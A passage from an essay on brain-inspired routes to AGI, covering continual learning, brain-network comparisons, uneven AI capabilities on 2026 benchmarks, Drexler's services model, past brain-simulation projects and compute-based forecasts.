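Once trained, a system can use less energy than a brain to answer a prompt. A brain uses 0.24 watt-hours, the energy of a median prompt, in 43 seconds, so the system uses less if a typical prompt would take someone ten minutes to answer. But long prompts and agents that work for hours use far more than the median. A company can also train a model once and run many copies, whereas every person has to grow up separately.

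In a 2024 podcast from The Transmitter, Zador suggests using spikes in AI models to save energy. That could make AI much cheaper to run, especially in a robot with a small battery. But judging by Byrnes's estimate of electricity costs, a company could afford a machine much less energy-efficient than a brain.

### What happens after training ends?

Most deployed LLMs have fixed weights. A model can learn an unfamiliar notation from one example in a conversation, but what it learns lasts only while that example stays in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Some products save notes for later conversations, which helps more with facts than with skills. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. A child who hears 100 million words by age 12 hears about 23,000 a day, so the window would hold about a month of what she hears.

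Developers could keep adjusting the weights after release, but ordinary training methods work badly for this. Besides forgetting old skills, a network can become worse at learning new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy was 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. A person who had learned to tell 2,000 pairs of animals apart would presumably not find the next pair harder.

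Dohare and colleagues largely fixed the problem by continually resetting a very small fraction of the units that contributed least, which gave the network new random connections to learn with. The fix took a few lines of code, even though the weakness had looked like a fundamental difference from brains. They tested it on networks much smaller than an LLM, so it may not be enough for one.

A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* says that the ingredients for lasting, efficient learning already exist, just as the ingredients of transformers existed for 20 years before anyone assembled them. Because no leading LLM uses them, the commenter sees no clear roadmap to when one will. The post's author expects a solution to combine an internal model of the world with some way of compressing the context into the weights. Brains presumably do both, but builders could work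 on either without knowing how brains do it.

### Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues recorded neurons in a late stage of the visual system while macaques looked at thousands of pictures. For each neuron, they found the weighted sum of an artificial network's units that best matched its responses to some of the pictures, then tested this on the rest. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better, although nobody had trained them on brain data. The best one accounted for about half of the variation that a perfect model could have explained.

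Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading or listening to sentences. The best transformers accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in some of the recordings, and models that were better at predicting the next word generally matched the brain better. This may be because brains and LLMs both learn by prediction and so arrive at similar internal representations.

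It could also be an artefact of the method. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If neighbouring scans end up in both the fitting data and the test data, a model can score well using only the timing of the scans. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from earlier studies and found that a feature containing only this timing information beat the LLMs. An AIhub interviewer speaking to Terrence Sejnowski raised a related doubt about the vision studies, which compared a few hundred neurons with a network of 10,000 units. With so many units to combine, a good fit is easy to find. Testing on new pictures guards against this, but a match still doesn't mean that the network works the way a brain does.

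Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision networks and found that convolutional networks and transformers matched human visual cortex about equally well. The images a network was trained on affected the match more than its architecture did. So builders can't use this measure to determine which architecture is closer to the brain's. The result fits the idea that very different learners pick up similar regularities when they see similar things.

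These AI systems are wired differently from brains, however. Nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", the historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Byrnes similarly observes that the cortex's local circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

### What LeCun and Karpathy think is missing

In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun argues that an intelligent system needs a model of the world to predict the results of its actions and plan. An LLM chooses one token after another, and he doubts that this can produce reliable long plans. He also thinks text contains too little of what people and animals learn by watching. He wants systems that predict an abstract description of what will happen next, because nobody can predict every pixel of a video. He often points to how fast animals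 and children learn, but his proposed design doesn't copy the brain's circuits.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that you can't tell an LLM something and expect it to remember. He loosely compared the transformer to cortical tissue and reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia, and said that nothing yet did the hippocampus's job. But he wasn't proposing to build a brain. He thinks of LLMs as more like ghosts than animals, because they learn by imitating documents.

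Progress since then has weakened part of this case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a system has to explore and plan. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard set-up, up from a best score of about 0.5% around the test's launch in March. People can solve all the games, so a gap remains, but an LLM-based system can evidently work out new rules and act on them. But it does this within a session, so the result doesn't address Karpathy's complaint about memory.

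AI systems' lack of lasting memory doesn't imply that AGI is decades away. A LessWrong commenter points out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became a central part of training every leading model within about a year, during 2025. The commenter thinks someone could invent a method for lasting learning at any time, and companies could then scale it up just as fast.

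## Can AI surpass people in some fields without being generally competent?

A chess program can beat everyone alive and still be unable to do anything else. On the uneven-competence view, AI may keep developing in roughly this way, surpassing people in more and more fields without becoming generally competent. This implies superhuman results where success is easy to check and practice takes few resources, and weaker results elsewhere.

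A program can practice a task many times when it can make and score attempts without anyone's help. If an attempt at a puzzle takes one minute, a single copy of the program can make 525,600 attempts a year. A system learning to run three-month building projects would get four results a year. Its developers could run many copies at once, but each copy would need its own site, builders and customers.

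Three systems fit this prediction fairly well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016, after learning from records of human games and then playing against itself. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. Biologists had spent decades measuring the structures AlphaFold learned from, but once those measurements existed, the program could check its answers against them as often as needed.

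### Performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the paper, which was revised in 2025.

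| Performance | Compared with people | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | As good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
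| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's rating depends on how well it does on most tasks, so it can do much better than its rating on a few. In 2023, ChatGPT was already "competent" at short essays but only "emerging" at mathematics, and its overall rating was "emerging".

A system like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is much harder to place than Deep Blue. It belongs in the general column, but its row depends on how many tasks count as "most". If it matches the median skilled adult on 75 out of 100 tasks, it's competent if "most" means more than half, but still emerging if "most" means 90. Morris and colleagues expect the right threshold to be very high, though below 100%, but they don't choose one. I would still put GPT-6 Astra at the very top of the emerging row, because many skilled jobs involve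 learning over months and its weights stay fixed after training.

Some researchers think the grid needs more than two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that the grid treats generality as either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column for systems that handle complex tasks in several domains. In that version, a system could be expert in many fields and only passable at everything else, roughly as the uneven-competence view describes.

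### The profile in late 2026

AI now scores very high in mathematics and on puzzles. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) covers FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) cover two tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. For robots, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index on household tasks, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a result from Mercedes-Benz production lines.

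| Test | What the system has to do | Best score found | Human level | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | No standard figure | September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule behind a grid puzzle from a few examples | 91.25% (contest winner) | 60% for the average person, 100% for expert panels | December 2026 |
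| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Work out the rules and goal of a new game by playing it | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 100% | September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's set-up | The same | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 100% | December 2026 |
| Car parts | Sort parts on a working production line | 96% (Gemini Robotics 2.5) | No figure | November 2026 |
| Household tasks | Do real chores with a robot | 12% | No figure, but most people can do them | 2026 |

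The two robot results show the pattern best. Parts on a production line look much the same every time, and it's easy to tell whether one has landed in the right bin, but every home is different. A robot that sorts parts correctly 96% of the time may be useless in a kitchen, which is why Morris and colleagues wanted to rate breadth as well as performance.

### How test conditions change the scores

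GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same ARC-AGI-3 games on the same day. It scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, and 99.9% with a set-up that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed the history as it grew. The model finished all six levels of one game with the new set-up, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official one. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but part of the apparent weakness did come from software that threw away the model's reasoning as it played.

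Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The standard set-up treats all companies' models alike, while the developer's set-up is closer to what customers might use. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

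How AI compares with people on ARC-AGI-2 also depends on which human score is used. Panels of experts solve every puzzle, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on these tests, reports that the average individual scores 60%. The best AI systems score well above the average person and slightly below the panels. The cost of running a system matters too. In early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 a puzzle, while systems that had to run on a contest's limited hardware had reached only 24%. By December the winning contest entry had scored 91.25%.

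Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, corrected the benchmark's math problems in June 2026, so the 97.6% isn't strictly comparable with the best score of about 5% from July 2025. But the correction can't explain most of a rise that large.

### Measuring unevenness

Researchers often call this pattern "jagged". O'Toole (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, traces the word to a 2023 paper on the "jagged technological frontier", which Ethan Mollick co-wrote, and to Andrej Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure it. For each test, they calculate

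z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other, so z = 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average. z is capped at 3 in either direction so that one enormous lead doesn't outweigh all the other results. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across the tests, so a model that is equally far ahead of people on every test has an index of 0.

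On a mathematics competition marked out of 15, entrants average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 (z = 1.99). On ARC-AGI-1, an older set of grid puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% (z = −1.02). With only two tests, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, about 1.50. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its index fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues take this as an example of a model becoming smoother.

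Two tests are far too few to show a trend, as the paper more or less acknowledges by calling the example simplified. Full marks on the mathematics test would give z = 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro already has 14.25 out of 15, so its measured lead in mathematics can hardly grow however much better it gets. Perfect scores on both tests would bring the index down to about 0.47, even if the model's real abilities had become more uneven. The human averages also come from different groups. People who enter mathematics competitions are much better at mathematics than most adults, so the model's lead in mathematics would be larger if it were compared with ordinary adults.

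The choice of human average can change whether a model looks better or worse than people. Vahdati and colleagues put the average person's score on ARC-AGI-1 at 77%, citing the same study. By that figure, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 75% would be slightly below average.

### Have the gaps closed?

Many weaknesses that people pointed to in 2024 and 2025 have gone, some quickly. AI systems stayed below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 for five years after its release in 2019. On ARC-AGI-2, leading models scored under 5% at its release in March 2025 and over 84% by February 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months.

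In early 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was impressively general but still worse than almost everyone at several things. He noted that leading models couldn't finish Pokémon, a children's game that takes days to play. By July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. Todd's list also included managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, handling people who are trying to cheat you, judging how confident to be, and learning from experience that extends beyond a model's context window.

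I know of no equally clear evidence that those gaps have closed. An older benchmark, TheAgentCompany, gives AI agents 175 office tasks in a simulated software company, and the best agents completed about 30% of them in 2025. That figure is probably out of date, given how much other results have improved since. Context limits have grown less. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a late-November ranking of leading models by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists nearly all context windows as 1 million tokens, too small to hold months of experience.

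*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that AI's remaining weaknesses have common causes, such as poor metacognition, the ability to monitor and control your own thinking. For example, a model working on chess endgames kept failing to produce valid positions. It could write excellent code and had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but it didn't use it. A student who gets a bad mark usually notices and tries something else. If the paper is right, improving self-monitoring could remove many apparently separate failures, and the brain would be a sensible place to look for ideas. But the example is limited evidence, because it doesn't show why the model failed to check its work, and engineers can also add a routine that makes it do so.

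### Narrow systems with great reach, or general systems with gaps?

Today's AI systems may be narrow but trained on a huge number of tasks, or they may be general with gaps that developers are filling. A narrow system should fail at tasks nobody trained it for until developers provide practice, while a general one should do reasonably well on them straight away.

The ARC tests were meant to show which reading is right by using puzzles that are new to the systems. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two or three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every kind of AI system, and concluded that all of them struggle to combine several rules. This supports the narrow reading. The rapid gains since then are harder to interpret, because developers may have trained their systems on similar puzzles, which would raise scores under either reading.

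A high score on ARC-AGI puzzles also doesn't require a general system. Vahdati and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and another with 76,000 that scored between 20% and 34%. Neither could hold a conversation. So a contest entry that solves 91% of ARC-AGI-2 may be as narrow as Deep Blue.

The evidence for the general reading is that one model can do many unrelated things. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished a Pokémon game. A new set-up could not have made Deep Blue much better at another game, let alone mathematics. I think this makes the general reading closer to the truth for leading LLMs, at least for work on a computer. They can do something useful on most new tasks, and when they fail, a better set-up or more training often helps.

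Others accept the general reading but disagree about the label. In April 2025, Mollick wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, but that they could be seen as "Jagged AGI" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, once dismissed AGI as a distraction and now says that a jagged version has arrived. Todd doesn't yet count a system as AGI if it is worse than almost everyone at important things. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, points out that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, so they draw different conclusions from the same results.

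Test scores also tend to make AI look more evenly competent than it is, because tests are easiest to write for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and training works best on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental abilities, and they think a system with a serious weakness in any of them would probably fail at some things most people can do. But they found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social understanding.

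### Could specialised services replace a general agent?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that we might not need to close all the gaps in AI's abilities. Companies mostly want AI for particular jobs, such as translating a document, designing a part or finding a bug. Drexler calls these jobs services. Each has a defined task and a limited budget, and ends when the task is done.

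Drexler then pointed out that developing AI also consists of such jobs, like collecting data, designing a network and testing it. If services can do those, they can produce new services whenever someone needs one. Together, the services could then do almost any valuable task, although none of them would be an agent pursuing its own goals over years. Drexler thought this path was likelier and safer than building one general agent.

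The main objection is that somebody has to coordinate the separate services. A company might use different services to design a product, negotiate with suppliers and write the advertisements. The design may need a material that the supply contract rules out, and a service that handles only design or only contracts won't notice. If a person coordinates everything, the company can go no faster than that person, just as faster coding speeds up research only so much. If an AI does it, the AI needs broad competence and has to keep track of a long project, so it starts to look like the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems that act for themselves would also outcompete ones that only give advice, because they can choose which information to gather and don't have to wait for people.

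If a project has 20 steps and each service gets its step right 95% of the time, the project succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If another service catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the project succeeds about 90% of the time. So a collection of services can work well where errors are easy to catch, but checking helps much less where an error becomes obvious only months later, when the product reaches customers.

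I think the objection shows that the system needs breadth somewhere, but not that it needs a single agent with long-term goals. A coordinating service could draw up a plan, assign the jobs and stop for approval. The 2023 grid separates a system's competence from its autonomy for a similar reason, and Morris and colleagues say that people may choose to give a very capable system little freedom to act.

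So far, the market has partly matched Drexler's expectations. Customers buy AI for limited jobs, but one general model often does all of them, because training a broad model once is cheaper than building separate systems for law, programming and customer service. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold remain in use where the data are unusual. Companies are also selling agents that work for hours with little supervision, the kind of product Branwen expected to win.

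## How long have brain-inspired projects taken, and what should a forecaster expect?

Nobody has built AGI by copying the brain, but people have been trying to build brain-like machines for decades, and some have given dates. Of the projects in the table, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project set out to simulate brain tissue in detail. Spaun, from the University of Waterloo in Canada, simulates several connected brain areas and can do a few tasks. Numenta and Vicarious started as companies that tried to turn principles of the cortex into software.

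| Project | Aim and date | Result | Why it fell short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Brain (2005–2024) | A simulated human brain by 2019 | 31,000 rat neurons in 2015, later 4.2 million | Little data on most connections |
| Human Brain Project (2013–2023) | Computing tools for brain research; its first leader also wanted a simulated human brain | Brain atlases, shared software, brain-like computers | Disputes over aims and management |
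| Spaun (2012 onwards) | Human-level artificial minds by about 2065 | Eight tasks with 2.5 million neurons; 6 million neurons by 2018 | Not yet due, but growth has been slow |
| Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project (2005 onwards) | Machines that learn as the cortex does, undated | Software that spots unusual data; a system that recognises 77 objects | No large-scale success yet |
| Vicarious (2010–2022) | General AI using ideas from the brain, undated | A program that solves CAPTCHAs; software for factory robots | Turned to robotics, then sold to Alphabet |

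### Simulated brains

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who started Blue Brain in Switzerland, said in 2009 that building a human brain was possible and "we can do it in 10 years". The journalist John Horgan quoted him a year later in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* and didn't believe it. IBM's Dharmendra Modha had built a rival simulation with about as many neurons as a cat's brain. Markram dismissed it as less complex than an ant's brain, but Horgan thought Markram's model was no better. Neither simulation had senses or could move anything, and the activity in both resembled a brain that was asleep or having a seizure. Horgan argued that neuroscientists didn't know what to put into a simulation and what to leave out.

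In 2015, Markram and colleagues published a model of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has 2.8 million times as many. Experimenters had measured only a small fraction of the possible kinds of connection, so the team inferred the rest from rules about where the branches of neurons come close together. A later version had 4.2 million neurons, still about one 20,000th of the number in a human brain.

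Modha expected the largest supercomputer to simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019, according to *Brains Like Ours?* (2010). In 2012 IBM simulated about 530 billion very simple neurons, six times as many as a person has, but the simulation ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. This didn't bring IBM noticeably closer to a thinking machine, because nobody knew how to connect the neurons so that they would think.

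The Human Brain Project is harder to judge. EMBS's *Mapping the Impossible* describes its aim as laying the technical foundation for computing-based brain research, and by that standard it did much of what it set out to do. But Markram, who led it at first, had promoted it as a way to simulate a whole human brain. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and the project replaced its leadership the next year. It received about 607 million euros of the roughly one billion announced at the start. MIT Technology Review's *The burgeoning field of brain mapping* reports Emily Mullin's 2021 conclusion that the big brain-mapping efforts hadn't led to a breakthrough in understanding how the brain works.

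Both projects are better evidence about whole brain emulation than about brain-inspired AGI, because neither was mainly looking for the cortex's learning method.

### Eliasmith's forecasts after eleven years

Eliasmith, the philosopher and engineer who built Spaun, made one of the few detailed forecasts for a brain-inspired route. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), he expected machines to match human intelligence and physical ability in about fifty years. He thought brain-like models, brain-like hardware and money were coming together for the first time.

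Some of his nearer expectations can now be checked. He noted that teams then working on neuromorphic hardware, meaning computers whose circuits work somewhat like neurons, expected to run millions or billions of neurons in real time within three or four years. Stanford's Neurogrid system reached a million in 2014. SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, got its millionth processor in 2018, which its designers thought would be enough for a billion simple neurons. But the real-time test its users reported in 2019 simulated a patch of cortex with only about 80,000. Intel built a system with room for 1.15 billion neurons in 2024, about five years later than expected.

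Eliasmith also assumed that the number of neurons a computer could run in real time would grow tenfold every five years. From Neurogrid to Intel's machine, it grew more than a thousandfold in ten years, faster than his long-run rate. But his own model, Spaun, grew far more slowly. In 2012 it had 2.5 million neurons and needed hours of computing to simulate one second. The latest version described in GESDA's *Artificial Cognition*, from 2018, has about 6 million neurons, compared with about 40 million if it had grown at his hardware rate. The 2018 version can recognise objects, follow instructions and solve parts of a reasoning test, which is impressive for a model built from simulated spiking neurons but well short of a system that can learn a job.

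Maass (2023), in *How can neuromorphic hardware attain brain-like functional capabilities?*, thinks better hardware hasn't produced brain-like abilities because engineers have pursued the idea half-heartedly. They use spiking neurons, which saves energy in some computations, but mostly copy the architectures and training methods of ordinary neural networks. If he is right, faster neuromorphic chips won't help much until researchers know which architectures and training methods to use on them.

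The philosopher Daniela Hill raised a similar problem at the time in *Future Games* (2015). She accepted that money, hardware and brain theory might all be necessary for artificial minds, but pointed out that they might not be sufficient, and that a large investment could produce no real progress. Eliasmith replied in *Mind Games* (2015) that researchers can build a mind if they have a good theory and the technology to implement it, and that the theory was already good and improving. I think Hill was right to focus on whether these conditions were sufficient, since Eliasmith had counted on the Human Brain Project's funding to guarantee a good measure of success.

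He also underestimated a rival approach. He wasn't convinced that standard backpropagation would work at a large enough scale, and he thought critics were probably right that huge amounts of data wouldn't solve the problems that animals solve. Scaled-up backpropagation then produced LLMs. His 2065 date could still be right for a brain-like machine, even if another kind of AGI arrives decades earlier.

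### Two companies that looked for the cortex's method

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the cortex learns. Its early software learned patterns in sequences of data and flagged unexpected changes, and the company sold it for monitoring computer servers. Numenta later worked on making ordinary neural networks run faster by leaving most of their units inactive, as the brain does.

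In 2024 Numenta launched the Thousand Brains Project, which is now a separate non-profit organisation. Hawkins thinks each column of cortex learns its own models of whole objects, and that the columns in effect vote on what they are sensing. The project's system, Monty, moves a simulated sensor over an object and builds a three-dimensional model of it. In 2025 its developers reported that Monty could recognise 77 household objects and their orientation, and had learned them with far less computation than a standard vision network. Needing less computation is an advantage for robots, but recognising 77 objects after about 20 years of work is slow progress towards general intelligence.

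Dileep George, another founder of Numenta, left and co-founded Vicarious in 2010. In 2017 he and his colleagues published a vision system that drew on the wiring of the visual cortex. It could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs, and solved about two-thirds of Google's after learning from few examples. Vicarious then concentrated on factory robots. Alphabet bought it in 2022 for about 100 million dollars, and some of its researchers joined DeepMind. Vicarious therefore stopped before anyone could tell whether its method would scale.

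### How little five projects can show

People who promise a brain in ten years get more publicity than people who decline to give a date, so a list of famous projects probably contains too many optimists. It may also leave out successes. Eliasmith's list of companies working on brain-inspired computing included DeepMind, which went on to build AlphaGo and AlphaFold, but most people now think of it as an ordinary AI laboratory. If researchers stop calling an idea brain-inspired once it works, the projects still called brain-inspired will always look like failures.

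You can get almost any forecast from the record, depending on when you start counting. Suppose an event has a fixed chance of happening each year, and you begin by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. If it hasn't happened in n years, Laplace's rule of succession gives

chance of it happening in the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

Counting from Numenta's founding in 2005, n is 21, so the chance that somebody succeeds in the next 20 years is 20/42, or 48%. Counting from McCulloch and Pitts's first model of a neural network in 1943, n is 83 and the chance is 20/104, or 19%. Neither figure is very reliable, partly because the yearly chance probably isn't constant, since researchers now have much better brain data and computers than in 2005.

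AI forecasts outside brain-inspired projects have also missed their dates. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast for 2010. Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would often fool people in five-minute conversations. GPT-4.5 did that in 2025, so Turing was right that it was possible, but his date was about 25 years too early.

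Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found in 2012 that many forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. SelfAwarePatterns' *Human level AI is always 20 years in the future* (2014) covers a study with the same finding and adds that experts did no better than anyone else. That addition is doubtful because Katja Grace of AI Impacts later reported that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with other people rested on a spreadsheet error. Even so, if forecasters choose "about 20 years" whatever the year is, their dates are weak evidence of how close anyone is to success.

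### Flourish and the Stanford Digital Brain Project

The largest recent private investment in brain-inspired AI is in Flourish, a company founded in 2025 by Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams. Reardon created Internet Explorer at Microsoft and later started CTRL-labs, a brain-computer interface company that Meta bought in 2019. Williams was a senior executive at Amazon. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), Flourish raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money.

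Flourish wants to map real neurons and their connections, find what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm", and reproduce it in a system called Cortex AI that runs on 20 to 50 watts. Flourish estimates that a graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. If the brain uses 20 watts, the card would use roughly 600, so meeting the target would cut power use by a factor of 12 to 30. As of June, Flourish hadn't demonstrated a system close to these goals, and Tech Times points out that a single core algorithm may not exist.

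The company is making two bets, and either could succeed without the other. It could find a learning method that works better than today's but needs a lot of power, or it could learn how brains save energy without learning how they think. Much of the brain's efficiency may come from its hardware, since neurons store and process information in the same place and are silent most of the time. A better learning method would matter more for AGI, because a company could afford to run a human-level machine that used far more power than a brain.

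Flourish's funding is comparable to the Human Brain Project's whole budget, but its goal is narrower. Wiring maps have revealed little about what circuits compute, so the company will probably need a candidate algorithm before it can learn much from its own maps.

Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and use them to train an AI model that predicts brain activity. Private donors, including the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, are funding the project, but Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount. The institute says the project aims to predict brain dynamics and speed up treatments for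 brain disorders, so it isn't an AGI project.

A model trained on these recordings might help someone building a brain-inspired system with its large-scale layout, by revealing which brain areas exchange information and when. It is much less likely to reveal the learning rule, because the recordings don't show how individual synapses change. They come from magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow over seconds in small blocks of tissue that each contain thousands of neurons, and magnetoencephalography, which is much faster but less precise about location.

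The project also follows earlier work on animals. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* introduces Andreas Tolias's digital twin of the mouse visual cortex, an AI model that imitates how the real tissue responds. Researchers can run experiments on such a model that would take far too long on a mouse. But the twin is a trained neural network, so they still have to work out how it produces its answers, much as Jonas and Kording had to with their simulated chip.

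### Can the brain's computing power date AGI?

Some forecasters have estimated how much computation AGI would take instead of judging individual projects. In a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, then projected when somebody could afford it. She based the estimates on several "biological anchors", including the computation performed over the course of evolution, the size of the genome, and neural networks about as large as a brain. Her median date was about 2050.

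The anchor closest to brain-inspired AGI is the lifetime anchor, which is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Cotra used a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a brain, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ calculations

She then multiplied this by about 1,000 to get 10²⁷, because human technology tends to be less efficient than biology and AI models need more data than people do. She gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, partly because 10²⁴ calculations would have cost only about 10 million dollars in 2019. If that were enough for an AI that could transform the world, she thought, some rich company would probably have built one.

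Training runs have since far exceeded the uncorrected figure. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Llama 3.1 405B, or 38 lifetimes of brain activity by that estimate, and the model wasn't AGI on most definitions. Either brains learn much more from each calculation than LLMs do, or the estimate for the brain is too low.

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence relies on a learning algorithm that is much better than today's neural networks and very different from them, that people could understand it, and that nobody has found it yet. Under these assumptions, Cotra's argument about rich companies fails, because a company can't run an algorithm it doesn't have.

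Byrnes also rejects the factor of 1,000. The figure of 10¹⁵ calculations per second is already an estimate of what a computer would need to imitate neurons, so he thinks the extra factor counts the same inefficiency twice. A computer running the algorithm directly should need less computing power than one imitating the neurons. He compares multiplying two numbers on a laptop with using the laptop to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them.

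This seems right for a mature version of a well-understood algorithm. It is less convincing for the first version that works, because a team that only half understood the cortex might have to copy many details in case they mattered. Byrnes allows for this by excluding the earliest, thrown-together versions from his claim.

He then estimates how long it would take to go from understanding the algorithm to training a powerful system. Neural networks took seven years to go from AlexNet, the 2012 program that made them popular for image recognition, to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Much of the same equipment and expertise would carry over to a new algorithm, so he guesses three to six years. If the new method could use as many chips at once as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, then training on 30 years of experience would take about 140 days. He thinks one or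 two full training runs might be enough, with many smaller experiments first. He concludes that the whole process could plausibly (by which he means a chance above 25%) take less than ten years, and that training could cost less than 10 million dollars.

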